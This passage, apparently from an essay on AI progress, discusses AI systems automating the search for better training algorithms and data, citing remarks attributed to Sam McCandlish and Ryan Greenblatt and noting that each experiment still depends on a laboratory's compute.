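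AI systems are now taking over some of the search for better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year trained on under 10²⁶ FLOPs") reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks this could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow. Patel and Han cite a similar remark by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that many past improvements in training data are the kind automated researchers could find just by trying things and measuring the results. Each measurement requires training a model, though, so the number of scores here again depends on how much compute a laboratory has.
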